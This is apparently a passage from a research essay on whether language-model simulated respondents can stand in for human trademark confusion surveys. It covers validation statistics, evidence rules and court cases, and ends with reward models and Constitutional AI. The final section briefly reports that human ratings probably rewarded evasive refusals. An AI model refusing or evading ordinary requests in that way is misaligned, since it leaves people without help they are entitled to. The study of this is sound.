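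Oh and Linzen would change the model itself, by training it on an amount of text closer to what a person reads and limiting its memory for earlier words. Limiting memory has some support, because models fit reading times better when researchers restrict their access to earlier text. A model trained on 100 million words might know roughly as many brands as a shopper does, but it would know the brands in its training text, while shoppers learn many of theirs from shelves, television and their parents' homes.

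## How to test a model against a human survey

To measure how much a model's knowledge of brands distorts a simulated confusion survey, a researcher could take surveys from real disputes, give a model the same products and questions, and compare its answers with the original results. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

### The missing experiment

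As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a litigated Eveready or Squirt survey on a language model. The closest work is a proposal by three consultants at the Brattle Group, which does expert work for lawsuits. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest that legal teams could use simulated respondents to check a survey's wording or to decide whether a survey is worth paying for. They think simulations could partly replace pilot studies, but they don't propose them as evidence, and they report no test on confusion. Their planned study is about social desirability bias, people's tendency to overstate traits that others admire.

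Other trademark projects use AI for different tasks. The International Trademark Association's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) is about helping examiners at trademark offices decide whether a new mark is too close to an older one. In Reichert's study of about 11,000 court opinions, a model accurately recorded what judges had written, which is a different task from answering as a buyer would. According to Tushnet, a hand check of 1,002 of the model's codings found 97% agreement on how much weight a court gave a factor and 100% on which side the factor favoured.

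Kaiser (2026) found that simulated respondents captured the overall patterns in consumers' answers but greatly overstated how likely consumers were to select brands. If simulated respondents also named brands too often in an Eveready survey, the raw confusion rate would rise, but net confusion would not necessarily rise.

### Choosing the surveys

A model can match one survey by luck, so a researcher would need a few dozen, each with the pictures that respondents saw, the exact questions, the coding rules, and the individual answers from both the test and control groups. The exact questions matter because wording can change the results. DeRosia's *Fixing Ever-ready* reports four experiments with people in which seemingly subtle changes to the wording of Eveready questions had a surprisingly large effect. A researcher who paraphrased the questions for the model could mistake a wording effect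 for a difference between models and people. The experiments by Beebe and colleagues would also be useful because they recorded how certain people were. The researcher could check whether a model's figure was closer to the human figure for all confused answers or for only the confident ones.

Some of the surveys should come from opposing sides of the same case, since these show how far two experts can disagree about the same products. The researcher would have to check that both experts measured the same thing. In *Deckers Outdoor Corporation v. Last*, the maker of UGG boots tried to exclude a rival expert's survey because it tested only for confusion at the point of sale. Deckers wanted a survey of confusion after the sale, as when someone sees the boots on another person's feet. The court was not persuaded. The researcher would need to run a separate simulation for each situation, and the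 difference between two such surveys would be weak evidence of human disagreement.

The collection also needs surveys that found little or no confusion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, reports that models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in a large set of repeated psychology and management experiments. But depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Such a model would do well on surveys that found confusion, but would also predict confusion where there was none. Trademark owners have little reason to file a survey that went badly for them, so the researcher would also need defendants' surveys, and perhaps new surveys on names unlikely to confuse people.

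Finally, the researcher must exclude cases that the model may have read about. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a likely example in opinion polling. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which researchers cite constantly, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as accurate as a poll of 345 people. On six other survey programmes, they were only as accurate as polls of 13 to 79 people. Bang and colleagues therefore collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after every model they tested had finished training.

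A trademark researcher could do the same with unpublished surveys, or commission new ones about invented junior products. Surveys from famous old cases could form a separate group. If a model did much better on those than on new surveys of similar products, it had probably learned the results. The products would have to be similar because some surveys are harder to predict than others. In the study by Bang and colleagues, for example, most models did better on the new polls than on the old surveys, apparently because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe.

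### Fixing the procedure

A researcher who can choose among dozens of defensible settings can nearly always find one that fits the human results. Researchers should therefore write down the model version, the persona prompts, the number of simulated respondents, the coding rules and the measure of success before seeing any of those results. They can tune the settings on some of the surveys if they leave the rest untouched until the end. Bang and colleagues, for example, developed their method on polls up to 6 November, froze it, and ran it once on 126 questions from the following two weeks, where their main findings held.

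Each simulated respondent should see only one product, as a person would. The same coders should classify the human and simulated answers without knowing which are which, although the models' longer answers may reveal their source.

The plan has to specify the measure of success because different measures can favour different methods. In the purchase-intent surveys by Maier and colleagues, a conventional machine-learning method ranked products much less well than the language models did. But PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* reports that the conventional method matched the spread of people's ratings better (0.80) than one of the language-model methods did (0.72). For a trademark test, the main measure should be the error in net confusion, with the raw rates reported alongside it.

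### Error bars and bias

Suppose that 30% of 200 people name Colgate when they see Goldgate, and 12% of another 200 do so when they see the control. Net confusion is 18 points, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 7.8 points.

With 5,000 simulated respondents in each group, the same formula gives a margin of only about 1.6 points. But this margin measures only how much the result would change if the researcher ran the same model again. If the model overstates net confusion by 8 points, the estimate will be about 26 points, with an interval from 24.4 to 27.6, far above the true figure of 18.

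One human survey can't reliably reveal an error of this size. Two surveys of 200 people per group, run the same way, could easily differ by up to 11 points by chance. Whether a model misses one survey by 8 points or matches it, its true error could therefore be zero or 8 points. Over 30 surveys, the chance errors largely average out. If the model overstated net confusion by the same amount every time, the researcher could estimate that amount to within about 1.5 points.

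The average error would be close to zero for a model that was 8 points too high in half of the surveys and 8 points too low in the rest. The researcher should therefore also square the differences, average them and take the square root. The result includes the human surveys' sampling error, about 4 points in this example, which the researcher can remove by subtracting its square from the square of the result. If the result was 9 points, the model's error would be √(9² − 4²), or about 8 points.

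### The human ceiling

A researcher could also test whether the model ranks the cases correctly by correlating the simulated and human net figures. Even a perfect model would not score 1, because the human figures contain sampling error. Suppose that true net confusion varies between cases with a standard deviation of 8 points and each human survey adds a sampling error of 4. A second set of human surveys would then have a correlation of about 0.80 with the first set, which is the human ceiling. A model that gave every true figure exactly would have a correlation of about 0.89. It would exceed the ceiling only because it would add no sampling error of its own.

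The easier way to measure the ceiling is to split each survey's respondents into random halves and compare them. But both halves answered the same questions about the same pictures, so this misses any disagreement caused by the survey's design. A better way is to have a second team repeat some of the surveys. The repeat of the Winebud survey found about six points less confusion than the original, a larger gap than sampling error usually produces with samples of that size. A model tested only against the original would have to reproduce that survey's peculiarities to score well.

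### How many people a model is worth

Bang and colleagues express a model's accuracy as the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. For a yes-or-no question on which a share *p* of people say yes, a sample of *r* people has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*r*. Turning this round gives the model's worth:

*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) / (the model's average squared error).

In practice, they average the top and bottom of this fraction separately over many questions. For example, a model that typically misses a rate of 30% by 10 points is worth 0.21/0.01, or 21 people.

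One study tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven large survey programmes. The models predicted the percentage of respondents who would choose each answer. Only the three smallest answered as individual respondents.

| Source of the prediction in Bang and colleagues | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 4 |
| Five open models, up to 27 billion parameters | 6–8 |
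| Average of people's answers to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| People's answers to the same question in another population | 10 |
| Middle-tier GPT and Claude models | 10–12 |
| Upper-tier GPT and Claude models | 14–20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |

On the newer polls, the range was 7 to 49. These figures are averages, and half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it did worst on.

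A model's prediction can also be added to a real survey as if it were *r* extra people. If 200 people give a rate of 30% and a model worth 23 people predicts 38%, the combined estimate is

(200 × 30% + 23 × 38%) / 223 = 30.8%.

The margin of error falls from 6.4 points to about 6.0. That might be worth a few model calls, but it wouldn't change many cases.

Adding more models barely helps, because they make the same mistakes. All 16 together were only as informative as 25 people. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. So if an expert runs a simulated confusion survey on two leading models and both give the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

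Adding real survey results to the prompt helped much more. In weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 31 people to about 50 when the prompt included the real results for half of the other questions in the survey. For subgroups such as older voters, it rose from 27 to 163 when the prompt included the result for the whole population. Most of the subgroup improvement came from simple arithmetic. If a model overstates support for a policy in the whole population, it probably overstates it among older voters too, so the known error for the population can be used to correct the estimate for older voters.

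The same arithmetic applies to a control group. Suppose a model predicts 38% for Goldgate and 20% for the control, and a human survey of the control finds 12%. The corrected prediction for Goldgate is 12 + (38 − 20) = 30%. Whether this helps depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the model's errors on the two products. If the errors are of similar size, the correction multiplies the model's worth by

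1 / (2(1 − *ρ*)).

At *ρ* = 0.8 the correction multiplies the prediction's worth by two and a half, but below 0.5 it makes the prediction worse. The accuracy of simulated net confusion depends on the same correlation. A researcher with several dozen surveys could measure this correlation, which would be one of the most useful results of the test.

### An interval that allows for the model's error

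Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, approach the question from the other direction. They ask how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the margin of error becomes misleadingly small. For a simulated rate *q* based on *k* answers, their 95% interval is

*q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)) × √(*C*/*k*),

where *C* is a number above 1 that widens the interval. In their illustration, the true rate is 40% and the model's is 60%. With six answers or fewer the interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more it no longer includes the truth.

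To choose *k*, the researcher needs past surveys with both human and simulated answers. The researcher starts with one simulated answer per survey, then increases *k* and counts how often the interval misses the human result at each step. The researcher keeps the largest *k* reached before misses exceed 2.5% of the surveys. The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because each human result is only an estimate. When an interval misses the true rate, the human estimate may still fall inside it by chance, so the observed misses could be as few as half of the real ones.

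Suppose this procedure gives *k* = 40 with *C* = 2, and the model reports 38% confusion for Goldgate. The interval runs from 17% to 59%. It includes the human figure of 30%, but it's too wide to show whether the model matches the survey. With 5,000 answers, the interval would have run from 36% to 40% and excluded the human figure.

Huang and colleagues compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. They imagine that the model contains a fixed group of real people and passes each question to one of them at random. Asking thousands of times measures the group's opinions very precisely but doesn't make the group any larger. Dividing *k* by *C* estimates the group's size, which is 20 people in the example. Huang and colleagues' measure is stricter than the one used by Bang and colleagues, who found that a version of the stricter measure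 gave values about half as large as their own on the older surveys.

The method's error rates were close to or below the target for eight models, tested on datasets of 385 American opinion questions and 412 school maths problems. A trademark researcher would have far fewer past surveys, and with *m* of them the guaranteed coverage falls by roughly √(2/*m*). A nominal 95% interval is therefore guaranteed only about 63% coverage with 20 past surveys and 85% with 200, though it might do better in practice. The guarantee also assumes that the new survey comes from the same pool as the old ones, which an opponent could dispute in almost any case.

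### Simple baselines

A model should also beat simple, inexpensive methods. For confusion surveys, the simplest is to predict the average net confusion of past surveys every time. A better method would use past cases to predict net confusion from how similar the two names and packages are and whether the products compete. If a language model did no better than this, simulating buyers would add expense without improving on a basic comparison of the products.

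Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, show why this comparison matters. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small some of each person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. Their baseline, which had no understanding of people, turned every possible answer into a sentence and chose the one closest in meaning to an answer the person had already given. They used two surveys, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles, and only the first was publicly available.

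On the public survey, all three language models beat the baseline whether they saw 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. On the unpublished survey, they had no clear advantage at 20%. At 50% Gemini and GPT did better than the baseline, and at 80% only Gemini clearly did. The models may have seen the public data in training, or they may have read more about automated cars, which researchers have studied much more than the unpublished survey's topic. With only two surveys, the study can't separate these explanations. Either would suggest that the models would be less reliable in a dispute over a new and obscure brand.

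The natural baseline for predicting an individual's answers is a table of how people with the same characteristics usually answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3) with this baseline and with conventional statistical methods. It used 10 questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. On the American questions, the language models at best tied with the baseline. On the international ones, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion.

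The models also exaggerated how much people's opinions depend on their group. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Differences between groups were typically two to four times too large, and the bigger models were no better. If Goldgate confused 30% of new dentists and 10% of experienced ones, a model that doubled the gap would produce 40% and 0%.

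Chen and colleagues gave the four models only demographic facts, so richer personas might do better, and none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. The study's baselines also had the advantage of learning from real answers to the same questions, which a trademark expert rarely has. For a new product, those answers don't exist until somebody surveys buyers, so a fair trademark test would compare the model with a table built from earlier surveys of similar products.

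### When a model can replace a coder

In some parts of a confusion survey, several people judge the same items, such as when they sort free-text answers into "confused" and "not confused". Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test for such work in 2025. The test requires at least three people to label the same set of items.

The researcher removes one person and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The researcher then calculates the percentage of items each one wins, counting ties as wins for both, and repeats this for every person. The model beats a person if a statistical test shows that its percentage is higher than the person's minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The allowance might be 10 percentage points for casual workers and 20 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half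 of the people.

Suppose three coders and a model sort 100 answers about Goldgate, and the model and the first coder are each compared with the other two coders. The model agrees with those two at least as well as the first coder does on 88 answers, and the first coder agrees with them at least as well as the model does on 90. With an allowance of 10 points, the model passes if a statistical test on the same answers shows that it trails the first coder by less than 10 points. Here it trails by 2 points and would only just pass.

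The test would be misleading if it were applied to respondents instead of coders. Coders should agree because each answer has a best classification, but the survey measures disagreement between buyers. If each product confuses 30% of buyers, a simulated buyer who is never confused agrees with 70% of real buyers, while a randomly chosen real buyer agrees with only 58% of the others on average. The simulated buyer would pass easily while reporting no confusion. The test also requires a shared set of items, which wouldn't exist because most respondents see only one product.

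### Correcting a model with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues describe two main ways to validate a simulation. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model matched people in one setting and then trusts it in a similar one. They argue that this can be useful for exploring ideas but can't rule out a systematic error in the new setting. Statistical calibration uses some human answers from the new setting to correct the model. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

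A researcher has a small group of *n* people with both a real answer *Y* and a model's prediction *f* for each of them. There is also a much larger group of *N* people for whom only predictions exist. The estimate is

(average *f* in the large group) + (average of *Y* − *f* in the small group).

Suppose the model predicts that 38% of 5,000 buyers would name Colgate after seeing Goldgate. It predicts 37% for the 200 people who took the real survey, but 30% of them actually named Colgate. The corrected rate is 38 + (30 − 37) = 31%. For the control, the model predicts 14% for the large group and 15% for the 200 people surveyed, of whom 12% named Colgate. The corrected control rate is 14 + (12 − 15) = 11%. Net confusion is then 20 points, compared with 24 from the model alone and 18 from the survey alone.

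The precision of the corrected rate depends on how well the model predicts individuals. The table shows two ways the model could have predicted 37% for the 200 people who saw Goldgate.

| People who saw Goldgate | Good individual predictions | Predictions unrelated to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confused, as predicted | 50 | 22 |
| Confused, but not predicted | 10 | 38 |
| Not confused, but predicted to be | 24 | 52 |
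| Not confused, as predicted | 116 | 88 |
| Margin of error on the corrected rate | 5.8 points | 9.3 points |

The 200 human answers alone have a margin of 6.4 points, so the correction helps slightly in the first case and does harm in the second. Later versions of the method avoid this harm by giving poor predictions less weight. But the first column assumes a correlation of about 0.6 between predictions and answers. Peng and colleagues' simulations of individuals averaged 0.20, and at that level even the best weighting would improve precision only as much as adding about eight people per group.

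Each prediction must be paired with a real answer from the same person, about the same product and question, and the model must not see that answer before making the prediction. The researcher can't pair a person who saw Goldgate with a prediction about the control, or compare 200 people with 200 invented personas. Huang and colleagues' method doesn't need this pairing, because it matches whole surveys with simulations of the same surveys. The alternative annotator test matches labels on the same items.

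### Wrong people or wrong answers

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that the small human group and the large simulated group represent the same population. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, point out that a simulated panel can fail because it contains the wrong people or because it gives the wrong answers for the right people. They split the total error into these two parts. For each kind of buyer, let *t* and *s* be that kind's share of the real universe and of the simulated panel, and let *h* and *m* be the real and simulated confusion rates. Then

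real rate − simulated rate = Σ(*t* − *s*)*h* + Σ*s*(*h* − *m*).

Suppose 80% of Goldgate's real customers are new dentists and 20% are experienced ones, and that 30% of the new dentists and 10% of the experienced ones are confused. The real confusion rate is 26%. A simulated panel has equal numbers of each group, and the model's answers put the confusion rate at 40% for new dentists and 10% for experienced ones. The panel's overall rate is 25%, so it looks almost perfect. But the wrong mix of dentists lowered the result by 6 points, and the wrong answers raised it by 5. If the expert corrected only the mix, the simulated rate would rise to 34%, which is 8 points too high.

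Tigre and Souto therefore want researchers to check, before correcting anything, whether the panel covers the same kinds of people as the target population, whether the model's answers are right for each kind, and whether different models agree. Failing these checks can be a reason to abandon the panel, but passing them isn't enough to trust it without human answers to the question at issue. Their version of correction also requires a list of everyone invited to the human survey, a record of who responded, and good reason to think that the people who didn't respond would have answered like similar people who did.

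That last condition matters most. In simulations where it held, the corrected estimates were close to the truth when at least one of the two statistical models behind them was right, although some nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 88% of the time. When people's choice to respond depended on the answer they would have given, the intervals almost never contained the truth. In a toothpaste survey, this could happen if people who remember Colgate's packaging well are more likely to finish the questionnaire. A human-only survey would have the same problem, and adding 5,000 simulated respondents would not fix it.

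A correction for the whole population can also make estimates for some groups less accurate. Tigre and Souto cite work by Krsteski and colleagues in which one correction increased the error for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7%. Similarly, an expert who corrected a simulated survey of all dentists could not assume that the figure for new dentists had improved. If the two sides disagreed about which dentists belonged in the survey population, the expert would need enough human answers from each group to check them separately.

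## What courts require of survey and machine-made evidence

An expert who had tested a model against dozens of human surveys would still have to persuade a judge to admit the model's results. In American federal courts, the main requirements come from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

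Judges can evaluate a survey using the reference guide by Diamond and colleagues, which covers whether the expert chose the right population, drew a fair sample, asked clear questions, kept interviewers from influencing answers, used a suitable control, and coded the answers accurately.

### Exclusion and weight

A judge who finds a flaw in a survey can exclude it, so that the jury never hears about it, or admit it and let the jury decide how much it proves. In a trial without a jury, the judge makes both decisions. The Kansas court that disliked the fixed order of the jackets gave that survey less weight but did not exclude it. The Jack Daniel's survey also stayed in evidence, even when its weight fell from "prevailing" to "little".

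According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had treated Rule 702's requirements as questions of how much weight evidence deserves, rather than whether to admit it. A 2023 amendment therefore added the "more likely than not" standard to the text of the rule. A judge who doubts that a method is reliable shouldn't simply leave the question to the jury.

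Excluding a simulated survey makes more sense than admitting it and giving it less weight. If a survey of people used a slightly leading question, a jury can reasonably suppose that the true figure is somewhat lower. But if nobody knows how far a model's confusion rates usually are from people's, or in which direction, a jury can't tell how much weight to give a simulated rate of 25%. A sample of 5,000 "respondents" might also lead the jury to trust the result too much.

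### A simulated survey under the usual checks

An expert could easily write persona prompts for the right universe but could not screen people as the LeSportsac survey did, because simulated respondents have only the buying history that the prompt gives them. Survey firms also verify that respondents are real, which is impossible in a simulation. For example, they contact some respondents again or block duplicate and automated entries online, where experts now have to worry about keeping language models out of their surveys.

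Sampling also has no clear counterpart when a language model answers the survey. The expert can match the personas' ages and incomes to those of real buyers, but there is no list of people to draw from and no response rate to report. The usual margin of error covers only the model's own randomness. The nearest substitute would be the model's record of errors in predicting the results of human surveys about similar products.

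The requirements for the product and the questions are easier to meet. The model can receive the same photograph and wording as people would, and the expert can prove this with a log. But the judge would also have to examine the persona prompt, which contains words that no human respondent sees. A persona "loyal to famous toothpaste brands" could push answers towards Colgate, just as a leading question could. The expert would also need to disclose any prompts tried and abandoned.

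In a well-run survey, the interviewers don't know who is paying for it, so they can't steer people towards the answer the sponsor wants. With a language model, there is no interviewer's tone of voice or listening bystander to influence the answers. But the model's training data may include coverage of the dispute. An expert can ask human respondents whether they have heard of the lawsuit and exclude those who have. Excluding one simulated persona doesn't fix the problem, because the same model produces the answers for all the others.

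A control group is simple to add to a simulation, which also has one advantage over a human survey. The same persona can see Goldgate in one session and the control in another with no memory of the first, whereas a person would remember the first box. Using the same personas for both removes chance differences between the two groups, but it doesn't bring the net figure any closer to that of real buyers.

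A simulated survey could pass the check on coding most easily. People who don't know which product prompted each answer can sort the model's answers as they would sort human ones, and the other side can be given all the answers. The other side can also rerun the survey if it can still get the same version of the model. Companies change and withdraw models, so an expert who expects a challenge might prefer a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy.

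An expert would find simulated responses harder to defend under cross-examination than survey responses. Survey respondents rarely testify, so the expert answers questions about them and can point to the reasons they gave for their answers. The reasons a simulated respondent gives are much weaker support, and the expert may be unable to say what produced the answer.

A simulated survey would therefore do well on the checks that concern record-keeping and badly on those that connect the answers to buyers. It could still be admitted in principle, because experts often testify from predictions, and a simulated answer is a prediction of what a buyer would say. But the expert would have to show that the predictions are accurate for the kind of question at issue. No published study has tested this for confusion surveys, so a judge would currently have good reason to exclude a simulated one.

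A defender of simulation could fairly point out that courts admit Eveready surveys even though nobody has validated most of them against what shoppers believe while shopping. But those surveys at least record what some buyers said about the product, which a simulation does not.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, but less clearly when nobody calls an expert. For example, a marketing manager might testify that she asked a chatbot who makes Goldgate and it answered "Colgate". Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes a similar gap in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), where he says that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

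The committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), it recommended publishing a draft for comment. The draft required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

The comment period ran from August 2025 to 16 February 2026 and included two public hearings. Of the 59 written comments that arrived in time, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. Some worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Others thought the rule was premature, and the Justice Department said it preferred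 no rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and federal public defenders disagreed that it was premature, because they already saw such evidence in criminal cases.

At its 7 May 2026 meeting, the committee decided not to advance the rule. But it revised the draft, which now refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

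The new rule would make little difference to an expert who relied on simulated respondents, because Rule 702 already covers that expert. But the draft note that accompanies it is a useful guide to what a judge might ask, since it borrows Rule 702's standards. In the note, the committee suggests that judges consider

- whether the training data represent the population in the case well enough;
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
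- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opponent has access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

The committee adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and prove that its error rate is low, for example with validation studies. For a simulated survey, this would make comparisons with human surveys the most important part of the case for admission. An expert could satisfy most of the points about records and access by using an open model and saving everything. The first two points are much harder to satisfy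 when the product is a new toothpaste and the survey population is dentists.

The committee planned to discuss the revised draft with AI specialists and litigators at its autumn meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for 15 October in Boston. Before the meeting, the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine, a problem that an admissibility test alone can't solve.

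The committee doesn't appear to have published a decision since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Even if they revive it, the earliest date for a rule was more than three years away as of May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

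### What practitioners propose

Weemaes and colleagues, consultants at the Brattle Group, see simulated surveys as a tool for planning human ones and not as evidence. They suggest that when the pool of relevant buyers is small, a legal team could use simulated respondents to look for likely differences between subgroups and save the real buyers for the actual survey. They also imagine research firms offering panels of simulated consumers as a "try-before-you-buy" option.

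Brattle's expert work includes surveys, so its business benefits from a cheap tool that helps lawyers decide to commission one, and could suffer from a tool that replaced surveys. The advice still fits the evidence that models estimate the size of effects badly. But early use is risky, because a model that wrongly predicts 3% confusion may lead a trademark owner to drop a good case without ever asking a buyer. Opposing lawyers could also quote the proposal if another expert offers a simulated survey as evidence, since survey specialists themselves describe the method as exploratory.

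As of April 2026, the International Trademark Association knew of no trademark office that had fully integrated AI into confusion analysis. Its report considers which AI methods might help with each of the 13 factors that American examiners use, named after the *DuPont* case. It recommends using AI to assist examiners, on the grounds that the analysis depends on context, perception and judgment that AI can't fully replicate.

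Examiners usually decide without a survey, relying on the evidence in the file and their own experience. An AI assistant would help an official estimate what buyers think, so a good result would not show that a model can replace survey respondents. INTA also has interests in the matter. It represents trademark owners and their advisers, who could benefit from faster and more consistent examination, and it commissioned the report from FTI Consulting, which sells data and AI services.

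### Experts who have used language models

Courts have so far dealt mostly with experts who used chatbots to help with research or to check their work. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal court in Minnesota rejected a declaration by the communication researcher Jeff Hancock because it cited articles that a chatbot had invented. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), the court objected to letting AI's answers replace an expert's own judgment, not to Hancock's use of AI itself.

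Greenberg Traurig reports that another court required lawyers to disclose the use of AI in expert evidence and called for a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. Some state courts use these hearings to test whether specialists generally accept a method. A simulated confusion survey would probably fail this test, since even consultants who favour the technique don't propose it as evidence.

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a lawsuit over the design of an axe, the court let an expert testify even though he had used ChatGPT. After finishing his report, he asked it how best to attach a hammer head to its handle, and the answer agreed with his. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that the court saw "little risk" that this had impaired his judgment. Unlike him, an expert who reported a simulated confusion rate would depend on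 the model for the opinion itself.

A copyright case in California offers a closer comparison, because an expert used a language model as a judge to produce evidence. Authors accuse the software company Databricks of training a language model on their books without permission. Judge Charles Breyer allowed the case to continue in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The defendants then challenged a witness who had used ChatGPT to assess whether an AI model had memorised works. They argued that prompting a chatbot and parroting its output does not make someone an expert, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026).

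In *Authors* (2026), Mealey's reports an August response from authors in what appears to be the same case. They argued that the witness is an expert in training and using language models, that his use of one for testing is no reason to exclude him, and that he easily passed the "low bar" for admissibility. That description of the standard is debatable after the 2023 amendment. His qualifications also address only part of the objection, because a qualified witness can still use an unreliable method. The authors also need evidence that the model judge's assessments are accurate.

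Breyer had not ruled by early December 2026. The judge had moved the hearing on excluding experts from 30 October to 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page on the case, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

A decision to admit the model judge's evidence would help a party with a simulated survey only a little. Both sides can check a model's finding that a passage copies a book by comparing the two texts, but when a simulated buyer names Colgate, the court has no real buyer's answer to compare it with. A decision to exclude the model judge as unreliable would matter more, because a party with a simulated survey would face the same objection and have less evidence to answer it.

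## Model judges in place of human raters

The witness whom the Databricks defendants want to exclude used ChatGPT as a judge in one lawsuit. AI developers use model judges on a far larger scale to train and test other AI systems. Like researchers who run confusion surveys, these developers often need to know how people would react, such as whether users would find an answer helpful or offensive.

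### From human ratings to a reward model

The usual method starts with paid raters, who see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. To test a finished system, developers count how often its answers win. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers first train a reward model, which is a language model that reads an answer and returns a score instead of text. They fit the scores to the raters' choices, usually by assuming that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

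1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, about 73% of raters should prefer A.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the main system so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The raters supply perhaps tens of thousands of choices, and the reward model estimates how they would have judged everything else. So even when people provide all the ratings, the system learns mostly from estimates of their judgments. Developers can also replace the raters by having a language model choose the better answer.

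### AI feedback step by step

In the best-known early version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of which answers were harmful. They began with a helpful model that would also help with harmful requests. They had it answer such requests, criticise its answers according to a written principle and rewrite them, and then trained it further on the rewritten answers. They used AI feedback in a second stage of training.

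1. The assistant writes two answers to the same request.
2. A separate language model reads the conversation, the two answers (labelled A and B) and one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The researchers record the probabilities that this model gives to "A" and "B" and scale them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, become 75% and 25%.
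4. They train a reward model on these percentages, together with human choices about which answers are more helpful.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Recording the AI judge's preference as a percentage worked much better than recording only which answer it preferred. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers, so the researchers limited those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

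Crowdworkers still judged the finished assistants, and they found the one trained on AI feedback significantly less harmful than one trained on human feedback. But the comparison favoured AI feedback in one respect. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". The human ratings used to train the rival assistant were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think they had probably rewarded evasiveness.

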